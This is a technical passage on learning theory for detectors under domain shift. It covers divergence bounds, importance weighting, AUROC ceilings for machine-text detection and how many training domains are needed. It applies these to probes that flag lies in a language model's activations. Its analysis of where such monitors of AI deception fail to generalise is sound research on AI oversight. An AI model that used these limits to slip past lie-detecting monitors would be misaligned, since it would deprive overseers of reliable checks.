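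Low accuracy from a domain classifier is also harder to interpret than high accuracy. For most classes of classifier, finding the best one is computationally intractable, so developers use one found by ordinary training. If it fails to separate the domains, the training may simply have gone badly. Its accuracy therefore gives only a lower limit on the divergence, but a guarantee needs an upper limit.

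High accuracy can mislead too, if the developers measure it on the transcripts used for training. With 2,000 transcripts from each domain, a linear classifier can separate the two sets perfectly even if the domains are identical, just as the probe can fit random labels. The full theorem covers this with an extra term,

4 · √((2d · ln(2n) + ln(2/δ)) / n),

where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of unlabelled items from each domain. For the probe with 10,000 transcripts from each domain and δ = 0.05, this term alone is 11.4. It falls below 1 at about 2 million transcripts.

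### Why λ needs target labels

Suppose the source and target transcripts have the same distribution of activations, so that Δ is 0, and some classifier makes no mistakes on the source. If the target labels follow the same rule as the source labels, λ is 0. If every target label is reversed, each classifier is right on the target exactly where it is wrong on the source, and λ is 1. The developers see the same labelled source transcripts and unlabelled target transcripts in both cases, so they cannot calculate λ from these data.

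With target labels, developers could take any classifier g and use Rₛ(g) + Rₜ(g) as an upper limit on λ. But they could also measure their probe's target error directly, and 738 labels are enough to estimate it to within 5 points. The bound is meant for cases without target labels, where developers have to assume a value for λ.

Some knowledge about λ is available from the other side, because it can't be smaller than the overlap between lies and honest responses allows. Suppose half the responses in each domain are lies, and let P₁ and P₀ be the distributions of activations for lies and for honest responses in one of them. A classifier that flags the region A has the error

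½ · (1 − P₁(A)) + ½ · P₀(A) = ½ − ½ · (P₁(A) − P₀(A)).

The difference in the last bracket is at most the total variation distance (TV) between P₁ and P₀, so the error is at least (1 − TV)/2. Adding the two domains gives λ ≥ (1 − TVₛ)/2 + (1 − TVₜ)/2. If both distances are 0.9, λ is at least 0.1. The lower bound may be higher for the probe, because the best region to flag need not have a straight boundary.

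This makes the bound loose even when the source and target are identical. In that case Δ is 0, and if the best probe has an error of 0.05 on both domains, λ is 0.10 and the bound for that probe is 0.15.

### Making the domains look alike

Since developers can estimate Δ, they can also try to reduce it. A common method is to train a network to compute features that let a detector make few errors on the source but don't let a domain classifier tell source from target. This makes both measurable terms small. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which both terms are zero and the detector is wrong about every target item.

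Each item is a single number. Source items are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. Target items are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive. A classifier that flags everything between −½ and 1½ makes no mistakes on either domain, so λ is 0 for the class of intervals.

Now suppose the network adds 1 to every item up to 0 and subtracts 1 from every item above 0. Both domains are then spread evenly from 0 to 1, and their divergence is 0 for any class of classifiers. But the two domains have opposite labels at every point. At 0.7, for example, a source item is positive and a target item is negative. Any classifier is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other at each point, so its source error and target error add up to 1. A classifier with a source error of 0 has a target error of 1.

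For a perfect source classifier, Δ/2 = 1 and λ = 0 before the change, and Δ/2 = 0 and λ = 1 after it. The bound remains true and equals 1 in both cases. The features have only moved the problem from Δ/2, which developers can estimate, to λ, which they can't. Zhao and colleagues also mention that methods of this kind failed to carry over from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers in real data.

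A difference in how common lies are can by itself cause errors in the target domain. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the probe flags the same share of responses in both. If the probe makes no errors in the source domain, that share equals the proportion of lies there. Suppose half the source responses are lies, as in many training sets, but only 1 percent of the target responses are. The probe then flags half the target responses, and at least 49 percent of all target responses are false alarms. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives a general lower limit on the target error in terms of the Jensen–Shannon divergence (another measure of distance) between the two label distributions. It calls algorithms that match feature distributions "fundamentally flawed" when the label distributions differ.

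### Which assumptions are enough

Developers may object that the opposite labels in these examples are artificial, because the topic of a statement doesn't change whether it is a lie. This objection assumes covariate shift, meaning that the inputs have different distributions in the two domains, but the same input has the same probability of being positive in both. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked whether covariate shift could replace a small Δ or a small λ. They considered every training method that receives any number of labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples.

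By the bound above, a small Δ is enough when λ is also small. Covariate shift cannot replace the condition on λ. The proof uses 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line, with the odd-numbered points as the source and the even-numbered points as the target. The hypotheses are thresholds, each of which flags everything to the left of some cut. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and the shares of the source and target in any interval differ by at most 1 in 1,000, so Δ/2 is at most 0.001.

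All the source points are negative. The target points are either all negative or all positive, and covariate shift holds in both cases because no point belongs to both domains. Any training method receives the same data in both cases. The two possible target errors of the classifier it returns add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. Therefore, for one of the two labellings, the method has a target error of at least ½ with probability at least ½, however large its samples are. The missing assumption is that λ is small. If the target points are positive, λ is 0.999.

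The covariate shift assumption is weak here because it only restricts inputs that occur in both domains. Two conversations hardly ever produce exactly the same 4,096 activations, so assuming that identical activations have identical labels is compatible with any labels on the new conversations. Developers who say that a lie is a lie presumably mean something stronger, that similar activations have similar labels, and they would have to state how similar.

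Covariate shift with a small λ does not guarantee a low target error either. Suppose the source is spread evenly from 0 to 1, with negative items between 0.97 and 0.99 and positive ones elsewhere. The target lies entirely between 0.99 and 1, on points that the source skips. If the target is all positive, a threshold at 1 misclassifies only the 2 percent of source items that are negative. If the target is all negative, a threshold at 0.97 misclassifies only the 1 percent of source items above 0.99. So λ is at most 0.02 in both cases, but the training method again cannot distinguish them. Δ is large, since 99 percent of the source lies outside the target's range.

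Covariate shift therefore can't replace either of the other two assumptions, and it is redundant when both of them hold. These results show that successful transfer must depend on some relation between the domains that covariate shift doesn't capture. They don't show that transfer usually fails, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues say that it works in practice.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues studied training with a few target labels, using a mixed error that gives target errors weight α and source errors weight 1 − α. The mixed error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α) · (Δ/2 + λ). If Δ/2 + λ is 0.9 and α is 0.9, this difference is at most 0.09. But most of the weight then rests on a small number of labels, so the measured error is less reliable. On sentiment classification data, intermediate values of α did better than using only source labels, only target labels, or equal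 weights.

### Importance weighting

A different approach drops the divergence and corrects the source sample instead. Let pₛ(x) and pₜ(x) be the probabilities of an item x in the source and in the target, and define the weight w(x) = pₜ(x)/pₛ(x). Under covariate shift, the probability e(x) that f is wrong about x is the same in both domains. The target error is then

Rₜ(f) = Σ pₜ(x) · e(x) = Σ pₛ(x) · w(x) · e(x).

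The expression on the right is an average over the source, so developers can estimate the target error from labelled source examples. They add up w(x) over the examples the detector gets wrong and divide by the total number of examples. They need no target labels, and the expression does not include λ.

The method requires overlap, meaning that every item that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. The impossibility examples above have no overlap. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that giving each missing point a tiny probability in the source would not change the outcome. Overlap would then technically hold, but the weights would be enormous, and a sample of realistic size would contain none of those points.

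How much a weighted sample is worth depends on how unequal the weights are. A common measure is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², equals n when all n weights are equal. It is much smaller if the target covers only a region that holds 1 percent of the source, with the same relative frequencies inside it. Items in that region then have a weight of 100 and all others have a weight of 0. About 100 of 10,000 labelled source examples fall in the region, so the effective sample size is about 10,000² / (100 · 100²) = 100. By the Hoeffding bound, the margin on the target error at 95 percent confidence is then about 14 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for 10,000 labels from the target itself.

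Weighting usually reduces the effective sample size far more when there are many inputs. For large samples, the effective size is roughly n divided by the average squared weight. If a single activation has a normal distribution whose mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, the average squared weight is e^0.01, or about 1.01, so almost nothing is lost. If 100 independent activations all shift by this amount, the average is e, or about 2.7, and 10,000 labels count as about 3,700. If all 4,096 shift, the average is e^40.96, or about 6 · 10¹⁷, so matching even one label from the target would take more labels than anyone could collect.

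Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, recommend reducing the number of inputs before computing weights, because this can raise the effective sample size. But if the developers discard an input that affects the label, items with identical remaining inputs may have different probabilities of being lies in the two domains. The covariate shift assumption would then fail for the reduced inputs even if it held for the original ones.

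Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) proved guarantees for importance weighting that hold even when the weights are unbounded, as long as their average square is finite. They also describe simple cases where the method fails. The general outlook is poor for high-dimensional data. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, found that the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under strong assumptions about how the domains are related and even if some classifier in a small class makes no mistakes on the target. In some settings, most of these examples can be unlabelled target items, which are easy to collect, and the number of source labels needed then depends only on the VC dimension in the usual way.

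Weighting can also harm training when the covariate shift assumption is false. Suppose the source from the last example also covers the range from 0.99 to 1, with positive labels there. Ordinary training chooses the threshold at 0.97, which has a source error of only 1 percent. If the target labels between 0.99 and 1 are also positive, this threshold gets them all wrong, while weighted training ignores the rest of the source and finds a threshold that gets them right. But if those target labels are negative, the ordinary threshold makes no errors on the target and weighted training gets every target label wrong. The labelled source data and unlabelled target data are the same in both cases, so developers can't use them to decide whether to weight.

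Reweighting requires the source to overlap with the target. If a share q of the target lies where the source has no items, the classifier's error on that share can be anything from 0 to 1, and the upper limit on the target error rises by up to q. When q is 1, the limit is 1, whatever the source error is. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the general point that adaptation is impossible without overlap or another assumption in its place. Every image from a new generator might well contain traces that no training image has, and a domain classifier that correctly identifies the domain of every held-out image would be a warning of this. Overlap is guaranteed when the target is part of the source population, as when a hospital trains a model on all its patients and then uses it only for women.

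### Bounds that researchers computed

Papers that propose bounds of this kind mostly use them to motivate new training methods. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 papers with such bounds. According to their overview, none of the papers had computed its full bound, and 22 of the bounds include a term nobody can estimate without target labels, usually some form of λ. They selected four bounds, adapted two to the PAC-Bayes framework that the other two already used, and computed all four for neural networks.

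The researchers designed two tasks to be favourable to the bounds. In the first, networks had to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Some images were plain and others had a photographic background. In the source, 1 in 12 zeros had such a background, 2 in 12 ones did, and so on, and the target contained the remaining images. The second task was to recognise chest X-rays without a medical finding. The source had 246,072 images, made up of one public collection and a fifth of another, and the target was the remaining 89,696 images from the second collection. Both tasks satisfy covariate shift and overlap by construction, and the largest weight is about 11 in each. The researchers also treated the weights as exactly known, which developers of a real detector could not do.

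| Bound | How it accounts for the change of domain | Computable without target labels? | What makes it loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Adds the difference in how often randomly drawn classifiers disagree on each domain, and an unobservable term | No | The KL term, or the unobservable term once KL is small |
| Multiplicative | Multiplies both the source error and the KL term by the largest weight | Yes, given overlap | The multiplication |
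| Importance weighting | Weights each source error, and multiplies the KL term by the largest weight | Yes, given overlap | The KL term times the largest weight |
| MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) | Adds a distance between the inputs of the two domains | Yes, under a smoothness assumption | The distance, which is the same for every classifier |

As before, KL measures how far training has moved the classifiers from the prior. When the priors were chosen without any data, all four bounds exceeded 1 on both tasks and were therefore vacuous, even though these image classification tasks were much easier than most domain changes a detector will encounter.

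The formula for importance weighting explains much of the looseness. For any fixed γ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Rₜ(Q) ≤ R̂ʷ(Q)/γ + β · (KL + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)n).

Here Q is the trained distribution over classifiers, R̂ʷ(Q) is its weighted measured error on the source, and β is the largest weight. Multiplying the last term by β has the same effect as dividing the number of labels by β, so with β = 100, 10,000 labels again count as 100. Dziugaite and Roy's network from the previous section had a KL of 5,144 with 55,000 images. Without a change of domain, the last term for this network would be about 0.19 at γ = ½, the value that makes it smallest. With β = 11, it would be about 2.1. A moderate shift can therefore make an informative bound vacuous even when all the assumptions hold.

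Breitholtz and Johansson then used part of the source data to set the prior. They trained a network on that part for one pass, centred the prior on the resulting weights, continued training on the whole source sample, and computed the bounds on the part not used for the prior. This made KL much smaller, and some of the bounds fell below 1 and came close to the target error. The additive bound was the tightest, but only because the researchers used target labels to compute its otherwise unobservable term. The importance-weighting bound was nearly as tight and didn't use target labels.

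Breitholtz and Johansson conclude that a tight and computable bound is possible in such a setting. This is an advance on bounds above 1, though it may owe more to the held-out data than to the theory of domains. When KL is close to zero, the bound is essentially a weighted test on source examples that were not used to build the prior. Its validity also depends on the weights, and they warn that small errors in estimating the weights could change the bound considerably. They also note that overlap fails in many standard benchmarks and tends to vanish in high dimensions.

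The MMD bound has been suggested for cases where overlap is doubtful. It requires each classifier's expected error to be a smooth function of the input, in a precise sense, and no test can confirm this without overlap. The bound therefore swaps one untestable assumption for another. A related kind of certificate assumes a limit on how far the target domain has moved from the source, and developers have to justify that limit in some other way. Guarantees that rely on many training domains replace the comparison of two domains with an assumption about where domains come from.

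### A ceiling on detection in the new domain

All these bounds are upper limits on error. There are also lower limits, which apply to every detector, however its developers trained it. One of them concerns machine-written text and depends on the same overlap between positives and negatives that sets a floor under λ. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that every detector satisfies

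AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2,

where TV is the total variation distance between machine-written and human-written text in the domain of use. Unlike a distance between two domains, a large TV here is good news for the developers.

The proof follows from the definition of TV. At any threshold, the detector flags some set of texts. The detection rate and the false-positive rate are the probabilities of this set under the two distributions, so they differ by at most TV. If the false-positive rate is x, the detection rate is therefore at most x + TV, and never more than 1. The AUROC is the average detection rate as x runs from 0 to 1. The bound x + TV contributes (1 − TV)²/2 + TV · (1 − TV) between 0 and 1 − TV, and the bound of 1 contributes TV from there to 1. The AUROC is therefore at most ½ + TV − TV²/2.

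With TV = 0.2, no detector has an AUROC above 0.68. An AUROC of 0.95 requires a TV of at least 0.68. For a detector run at a fixed false-positive rate, the intermediate step is more useful than the final formula. With TV = 0.2 and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, no detector catches more than 21 percent of machine-written texts.

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV will shrink as language models become better at imitating human writing. The theorem doesn't give the value of TV for any model, and TV is hard to estimate for the reasons mentioned earlier. TV also depends on the length and type of text, so the ceiling on detector performance can be low for single sentences and high for long essays.

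Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied, in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, that a detector can often use several texts from the same source, for instance many posts from one account. As long as TV is above zero for one text, the TV between collections of n independent texts approaches 1 as n grows. The Hoeffding bound shows how quickly:

1. Choose a set of texts that has the probability p among human texts and p + TV among machine texts. Such a set exists by the definition of TV.
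2. Count what share of the n texts from one account belongs to the set, and flag the account if the share exceeds p + TV/2.
3. An error requires the share to be off by at least TV/2. By the Hoeffding bound, the probability of this is at most exp(−n · TV²/2), for human accounts and for machine accounts alike.

With TV = 0.2, 231 texts are enough for a false-positive rate of 1 percent and a detection rate of 99 percent. The number needed is proportional to 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples it.

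The two results are compatible because the ceiling depends on the TV of whatever the detector receives as one item, and a collection of 231 texts has a much larger TV than a single text. The reply helps a platform that wants to identify automated accounts, but not a teacher with one essay, because the sentences in an essay are not independent samples.

Chakraborty and colleagues call the required number of texts a sample complexity. It counts the unlabelled texts needed at test time to reach a verdict about one account, not the examples needed for training, and it assumes that a suitable set of texts is already known. Testing more texts per account can't correct for training on the wrong domain, and the upper limit on performance for single texts stays the same regardless of the amount of training data.

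Collecting more texts per account can make a detector's errors worse in a new domain. Suppose a detector flags 30 percent of machine texts and 10 percent of human texts in the source domain, so its developers flag any account with more than 20 percent of its texts flagged. In the target domain, the detector flags 25 percent of human texts. With 1,000 independent texts per account, the rule flags more than 99 percent of the human authors.

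## How many training domains are needed

Premise 4 requires the training domains to be numerous and varied enough for the hypothesis class in use. To calculate how many are needed, theorists model domains as random draws from a common source, as they do with examples in the earlier bounds.

### Domains as random draws

The model has two levels of sampling. Training domains come independently from a domain distribution, which assigns a probability to every domain the detector could meet. Labelled examples then come from each training domain. Domains that appear after training come from the same domain distribution.

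Blanchard and colleagues formulated the problem in 2011. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) describes their motivating case, the automatic sorting of cells. Each patient's cells form a domain, and the classifier might have to decide whether a cell is a lymphocyte, a kind of white blood cell. New patients are plausibly random draws from a population, but image generators are harder to think of in this way. Detector developers choose which generators to collect, many generators derive from the same few models, and next year's may use methods that nobody has invented yet. The two-level model therefore assumes premise 3 without supporting it.

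A detector can do well on average across domains and still fail completely on many of them. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a classifier that makes no errors on three quarters of the domains and gets everything wrong on the rest, for an average error of 0.25.

A low average error across domains is easier to achieve than a low error on almost every domain. The average error equals the error on the mixture of all the domains, which can be treated as a single domain. Drawing one labelled example from each of n random domains gives an independent sample of size n from this mixture, so the single-domain bounds apply directly.

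Under the stricter goal, a classifier fails on a domain if its error there is above a threshold τ, for instance 0.3. The developers want a classifier that fails on at most a share γ of new domains, and they accept a probability δ of having drawn misleading training domains. The number of training domains needed to meet this goal is the domain sample complexity. A classifier with an average error of a can still fail on up to a/τ of the domains. With τ = 0.3, an average error of 0.02 allows failure on nearly 7 percent of them.

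### Counting domains for a finite class

Suppose the class contains a finite number of classifiers, |H|. Suppose also, for now, that the developers know each classifier's true error on every training domain and choose one that passes on all n domains.

1. Take a classifier that fails on more than a share γ of all domains. It passes on one random domain with a probability below 1 − γ, and on n independent ones with a probability below (1 − γ)ⁿ.
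2. By the union bound, the probability that any such classifier passes on all n training domains is at most |H| · (1 − γ)ⁿ.
3. Since (1 − γ)ⁿ is at most exp(−γn), this probability is at most δ once n reaches ln(|H|/δ)/γ.

With a million classifiers and γ = δ = 0.05, the formula in step 3 gives 337 domains (solving step 2 exactly gives 328). The class of 100-token written instructions from the earlier example requires about 21,700 domains, because the natural logarithm of its size is about 1,082.

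Developers often have about ten training domains. A classifier that fails on half of all domains has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing on ten random ones, so if a million such classifiers failed independently, nearly a thousand would pass on all ten. A classifier chosen from a class of a million because it passes on ten training domains is guaranteed only to fail on at most 81 percent of new domains.

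### The domain shattering dimension

The count above doesn't help with the probe, because its class contains infinitely many classifiers. Dwork and colleagues solve this by counting patterns over domains, as Vapnik and Chervonenkis did over examples. Each pattern records which domains a classifier succeeds on and which it fails on.

They assume that the class contains a universally good classifier, meaning one whose error is acceptable on every domain, though not necessarily the lowest possible on any of them. Another classifier might reach 1 percent error on one domain by relying on something peculiar to that domain, and fail elsewhere. They assume nothing else about how the domains are related.

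The definition of the domain shattering dimension uses a margin α as well as the threshold τ. The class shatters a set of domains if, for every way of dividing the set into two groups, some classifier in the class has an error below τ − α on each domain in the first group and above τ on each domain in the second. The domain shattering dimension is the size of the largest set of domains the class shatters. Below, d is this dimension and VC is the VC dimension.

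Suppose each of 4,096 kinds of lie shows up in a different entry of the activations. In domain i, entry i is 1 for lies and −1 for honest responses, and all other entries are 0. A probe whose constant b is zero classifies every response in domain i correctly if the weight wᵢ is positive and incorrectly if it is negative. The signs of the weights can be chosen freely, so every pattern of success and failure across the domains is possible, and d is 4,096.

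The threshold must be the same for all domains. An older measure, the fat-shattering dimension, lets it vary between domains, and Dwork and colleagues show that this can overstate the number of domains needed. If every classifier in the class has an error below 0.3 on every domain, developers who would accept an error of 0.3 need no training domains. The older measure may still be large, because the classifiers' errors can fall above or below 0.1 in every possible combination across many domains.

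### Pooled and min-max training

Developers usually pool the examples from all training domains and look for the classifier with the fewest errors overall, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Dwork and colleagues instead analyse min-max training, which picks the classifier with the lowest measured error on its worst training domain.

Suppose pooled training and min-max training each select from the same two classifiers. Classifier A has an error of 0.3 on every domain. Classifier B has an error of 0 on half the domains and 0.5 on the other half. B's average error is 0.25, so pooled training tends to select B, even though B does no better than chance on half the domains when lies and honest responses are equally common. Min-max training selects A if at least one training domain comes from the half where B's error is 0.5.

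Adding domains doesn't fix this problem with pooled training. With ten equally large training domains, B has the lower pooled error about 62 percent of the time. With a hundred, this rises to 97 percent, because the pooled error becomes a better estimate of the average error, and B's average error is lower.

Someone who checks a random mixture of items from all domains may reasonably want B. A developer who promises customers that the detector will work on their material needs A, or something better than either. However, a single domain with bad labels can determine the outcome of min-max training.

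### The upper bound and its proof

Suppose the universally good classifier has an error of at most τ − α − 2ε on every domain, where ε is the precision with which the developers can measure errors within a domain. According to the theorem of Dwork and colleagues, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new domains on which the min-max classifier has an error above τ is at most

C · (d · ln²n + ln(1/δ)) / n,

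where C is a constant that they leave unspecified. With τ = 0.3, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the universally good classifier needs an error of at most 0.16 everywhere.

The proof treats each domain as a single point.

1. For each classifier, label a domain 1 if the error there is above τ and 0 if it is below τ − α. If the error lies in between, leave the label undefined. A function with gaps of this kind is a partial concept. The VC dimension of the resulting class of partial concepts is d, by definition.
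2. On every training domain, the min-max classifier's error is below τ − α. Its measured error is no higher than the worst measured error of the universally good classifier, and measurement adds at most ε on each side. All n training domains therefore get the label 0.
3. The theorem is false for a sample only if some classifier has the label 0 on all n training domains but the label 1 on more than a share γ of new ones. Imagine a second sample of n domains. Such a classifier probably has the label 1 on more than γn/2 of them.
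4. By a lemma of Alon and colleagues, it is possible to fill in the gaps so that only about (2n)^(d · ln 2n) different patterns remain on the 2n domains, up to a constant in the exponent.
5. For any one pattern, the chance that a random division puts all the failures into the second sample is at most (1 − γ/4)ⁿ. The union bound over the patterns completes the proof, as in the finite case.

The extra logarithm in step 4 is the reason for ln²n in the bound. For functions without gaps, the exponent would be only d.

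From step 3 onwards, the proof applies to any classifier in the class whose true error is below τ − α on all n training domains, whether or not the developers found it by min-max training. The proof uses the universally good classifier only to guarantee that such a classifier exists.

Min-max training, as analysed, needs error estimates within ε for every classifier in the class at once. For the probe and ε = 0.05, the explicit VC bound required about 160 million examples from a single domain. Developers can instead test the finished probe on held-out examples from each training domain. By the Hoeffding bound, about 1,760 examples per domain are enough to estimate the probe's error on 328 domains at once, with the same precision and 95 percent confidence.

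The number of domains is a bigger obstacle. If C were 1 and γ = δ = 0.05, the bound would require about 1,020 domains even with d = 1, and about 24 million with d = 4,096.

### The lower bound

The upper bound is loose for some families of domains. In the example with 4,096 kinds of lie, a developer who knows that lies always raise the relevant entry can make all the weights positive and needs no training domains. No lower bound based on d can therefore hold for every family, so Dwork and colleagues prove theirs for a slightly larger family.

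For each domain in the shattered set, the construction adds a counterpart with the labels reversed. The counterpart is diluted with examples from an easy domain, on which every classifier in the class is right, so that a universally good classifier still exists. This leaves d unchanged. A developer who has seen neither the original domain nor its counterpart cannot know which of the two will occur.

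The hard domain distribution gives most of its probability to the easy domain and divides the remaining 4γ evenly among d others, each of which is either an original or its counterpart. No method can do better than guess between the two on a domain that the developers haven't seen, so the developers have to see about half of the d domains. Each draw produces one of these with probability 4γ, and the resulting lower bound on n is d/(16γ), or 5,120 domains for d = 4,096 and γ = 0.05.

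In the same example without the easy domain, suppose all 4,096 kinds of lie are equally common, and some raise their entry while others lower it. A probe trained on n random domains gets the sign right for every kind in its training data and, by chance, for half of the rest. For the probe to fail on no more than 5 percent of domains, its training data must include about 90 percent of the kinds, which takes about 9,400 training domains.

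The lower bound has the same form as the upper bound up to a factor of ln²n, but it applies to a somewhat stricter threshold. With τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, it concerns classifiers whose error stays below about 0.22. Dwork and colleagues call their extension of the family mild, but developers may disagree, since the added domains are mostly ones in which the cues for lying are reversed. If developers have good reason to exclude such domains, they may need far fewer training domains than one would estimate from d.

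### How large the dimension can be

When domains are similar, d is small. Dwork and colleagues measure the distance between two domains as the largest difference in error over all classifiers with error at most τ on at least one of them. If every domain lies within α/2 of a single reference domain, d is at most 1, and one training domain is enough. More generally, d is at most the number of reference domains needed for every domain to lie within α/2 of at least one. If twelve reference generators covered all present and future generators in this way, d would be at most 12, but confirming this would require labelled images from the future generators.

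For any family of domains, d is at most a constant times VC · ln(1/α), where VC is the VC dimension of the class. A class that is PAC learnable on one domain is therefore also learnable across domains. For the probe with α = 0.1, this upper bound is about 9,400 times the constant.

The margin is essential. Dwork and colleagues take a class of thresholds on a line, which has a VC dimension of 1, and construct domains in which the error moves slightly above and below 0.3 as the threshold moves. These changes occur at different thresholds in different domains, so the class can shatter many domains. Shattering ten this way requires α to be below about 0.00024. A developer can ignore such patterns if the difference between 30.00 and 29.98 percent error doesn't matter to them.

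*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) studies predictors that may answer with a set of labels, such as "lie", "honest" or both. A predictor fails on a domain if, for either label, its answer omits the correct label too often. This criterion limits missed lies and mislabelled honest responses separately. Without a margin, linear predictors for two labels can shatter at most four domains if they take one input variable, but any number if they take two or more. In the latter case, no number of training domains guarantees uniform convergence. The lack of a margin probably explains most of the contrast with the result of Dwork and colleagues.

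Tsibulsky and colleagues get a finite number of training domains by assuming that the inputs for each label have a normal distribution whose covariance has the same shape in every domain. The number of domains needed is then proportional to the number of inputs divided by γ². For two labels, 4,096 inputs and γ = δ = 0.05, their formula gives about 6.6 million domains if its constant is 1.

The dimension can also be huge when the task is easy. Suppose the first entry of the activations is 1 for lies and −1 for honest responses in every domain, and each of 4,095 topics switches on a different one of the other entries. A probe that uses only the first entry is always right. But the class also contains probes that put a large weight on some of the topic entries and so flag every response about those topics. If half the responses are honest, such a probe has an error of 0.5 on those domains and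 0 on the others. The class therefore shatters all 4,095 domains, even though ordinary training on a single one, starting from zero weights, would probably find the probe that works on all of them. Like the divergence between two domains, the dimension is a maximum over the whole class, so it can depend on classifiers that nobody would deploy.

Dwork and colleagues compute d only for constructed examples. They describe it as "generally difficult to compute", like the VC dimension, and leave methods for estimating it to future work. Developers could establish a lower bound by taking five domains and trying to train 32 probes, one for each pattern of success and failure across them. If all 32 attempts worked, d would be at least 5. But a guarantee needs an upper bound that holds for every classifier in the class and every domain that might occur. A developer who cites the theorem to support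 a product would therefore have to assume a value for d.

### More examples from the same domains

Labelled examples from a single domain are often easy to produce, since a developer with an image generator can make a million images overnight. But in the example with 4,096 kinds of lie, a million transcripts from each of five domains determine only five weights and provide no information about the other 4,091.

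Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, prove a lower bound for the case in which the learner knows each training domain completely, as if it had infinitely many examples. They measure excess error, the average error across domains minus that of the best possible classifier. For any training method, there is a domain distribution on which the expected excess error is at least

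c · min( (m − 1)/(n · h), √((m − 1)/n) ),

where n is the number of training domains, m is the number of distinct inputs and c is an unspecified constant. The number h, between 0 and 1, measures how consistent the labels are from one domain to the next.

In the hard instance, each domain draws its own label for each input at random, and the learner has to find out which label is more common across domains. With h = 0.2, the more common label occurs in 60 percent of domains. A majority vote over nine domains picks the wrong label about 27 percent of the time, and a vote over 99 domains about 2 percent of the time. Another million examples of the same input from one domain wouldn't help, because they would all have that domain's label.

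If h is larger than √((m − 1)/n), the bound's first term is smaller, and halving the excess error takes at least twice as many domains. If h is smaller, meaning labels are less consistent, the second term applies, and halving the excess error takes four times as many. The theorem of Dwork and colleagues has no second case because a universally good classifier rules out this much inconsistency. In the hard instance with h = 0.2, even the best classifier is wrong about each input in 40 percent of domains.

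Two conditions limit what the bound implies for a real detector. First, it applies only if there are at least as many training domains as the VC dimension, so the probe needs at least 4,097. Wang and colleagues suggest that the excess error may be even higher with fewer domains, but they don't prove it. Second, the full factor of m − 1 can apply only where a single domain contains little information about most inputs. If the training data included every domain's label for all m inputs, and every domain gave those inputs the same weights, a majority vote would have an excess error of at most about 0.6/√n, however large m is.

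Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, assume no distribution over domains and let an adversary choose both the training domains and the new one. Developers can then only discard the classifiers that do badly on the training domains. The data give no reason to prefer any of the remaining classifiers, so the guarantee is that the chosen one will do at most slightly worse on the new domain than the worst of them. If all the training domains are identical, some of the remaining classifiers may fail completely on other domains, which would make the guarantee vacuous.

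The number of labels needed depends on how strictly developers discard classifiers. If a classifier must do well on all k training domains, the total number of labelled examples grows in proportion to k times the VC dimension. If it may fail on, for example, 10 percent of them, the total is proportional to the VC dimension alone. With 1,000 domains, this reduces the total by a factor of about 100, ignoring logarithmic factors. The relaxed rule also helps when an occasional domain has bad labels.

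When *Rural Readiness* applies this result to randomly drawn domains, the result reduces only the number of labels needed. The number of domains must still grow with the domain shattering dimension, and the tolerated 10 percent is added to the share of new domains on which the classifier may fail. Developers with a fixed labelling budget should therefore probably spread it over more domains.

*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) argues that the number of examples needed per domain falls towards a fixed minimum as the number of domains grows. The proof doesn't establish this, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for a classifier fixed before the data is seen, and the proof applies it to classifiers fitted to that data.

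### Benchmarks and an experiment with up to 192 domains

Standard benchmarks have few domains. Wang and colleagues list the seven datasets of DomainBed, a widely used collection, and each has between three and six domains, including the one reserved for testing. The datasets they list from WILDS, which is based on real applications, have between 5 and 323 domains, except for one chemistry dataset with 120,084. Only the chemistry dataset has the 328 domains that the finite count requires for a class of a million classifiers.

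Wang and colleagues tested the effect of adding training domains on ColoredMNIST, where new domains are easy to generate. The task is to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that relies on the digit's shape can be at most 75 percent accurate. Each image is red or green, and the colour disagrees with the label with a probability p that differs between domains. In the usual version, p is 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training domains and 0.9 in the test domain, and the best known method does no better than guessing.

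Wang and colleagues drew p at random between 0 and 1 for each training domain and tested at p = 0.5, where the colour is uninformative. They compared nine training methods, running each five times. The table shows the accuracy of three methods in percent. GroupDRO gives more weight to the training domains with the highest loss, much like min-max training. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) aims to learn features for which the same classifier is best in every domain.

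| Training domains | Pooled training | GroupDRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0 | 67.1 | 55.0 |
| 8 | 71.8 | 72.0 | 62.8 |
| 12 | 72.8 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| 24 | 73.3 | 73.6 | 69.1 |
| 48 | 73.9 | 74.0 | 72.2 |
| 96 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.8 |
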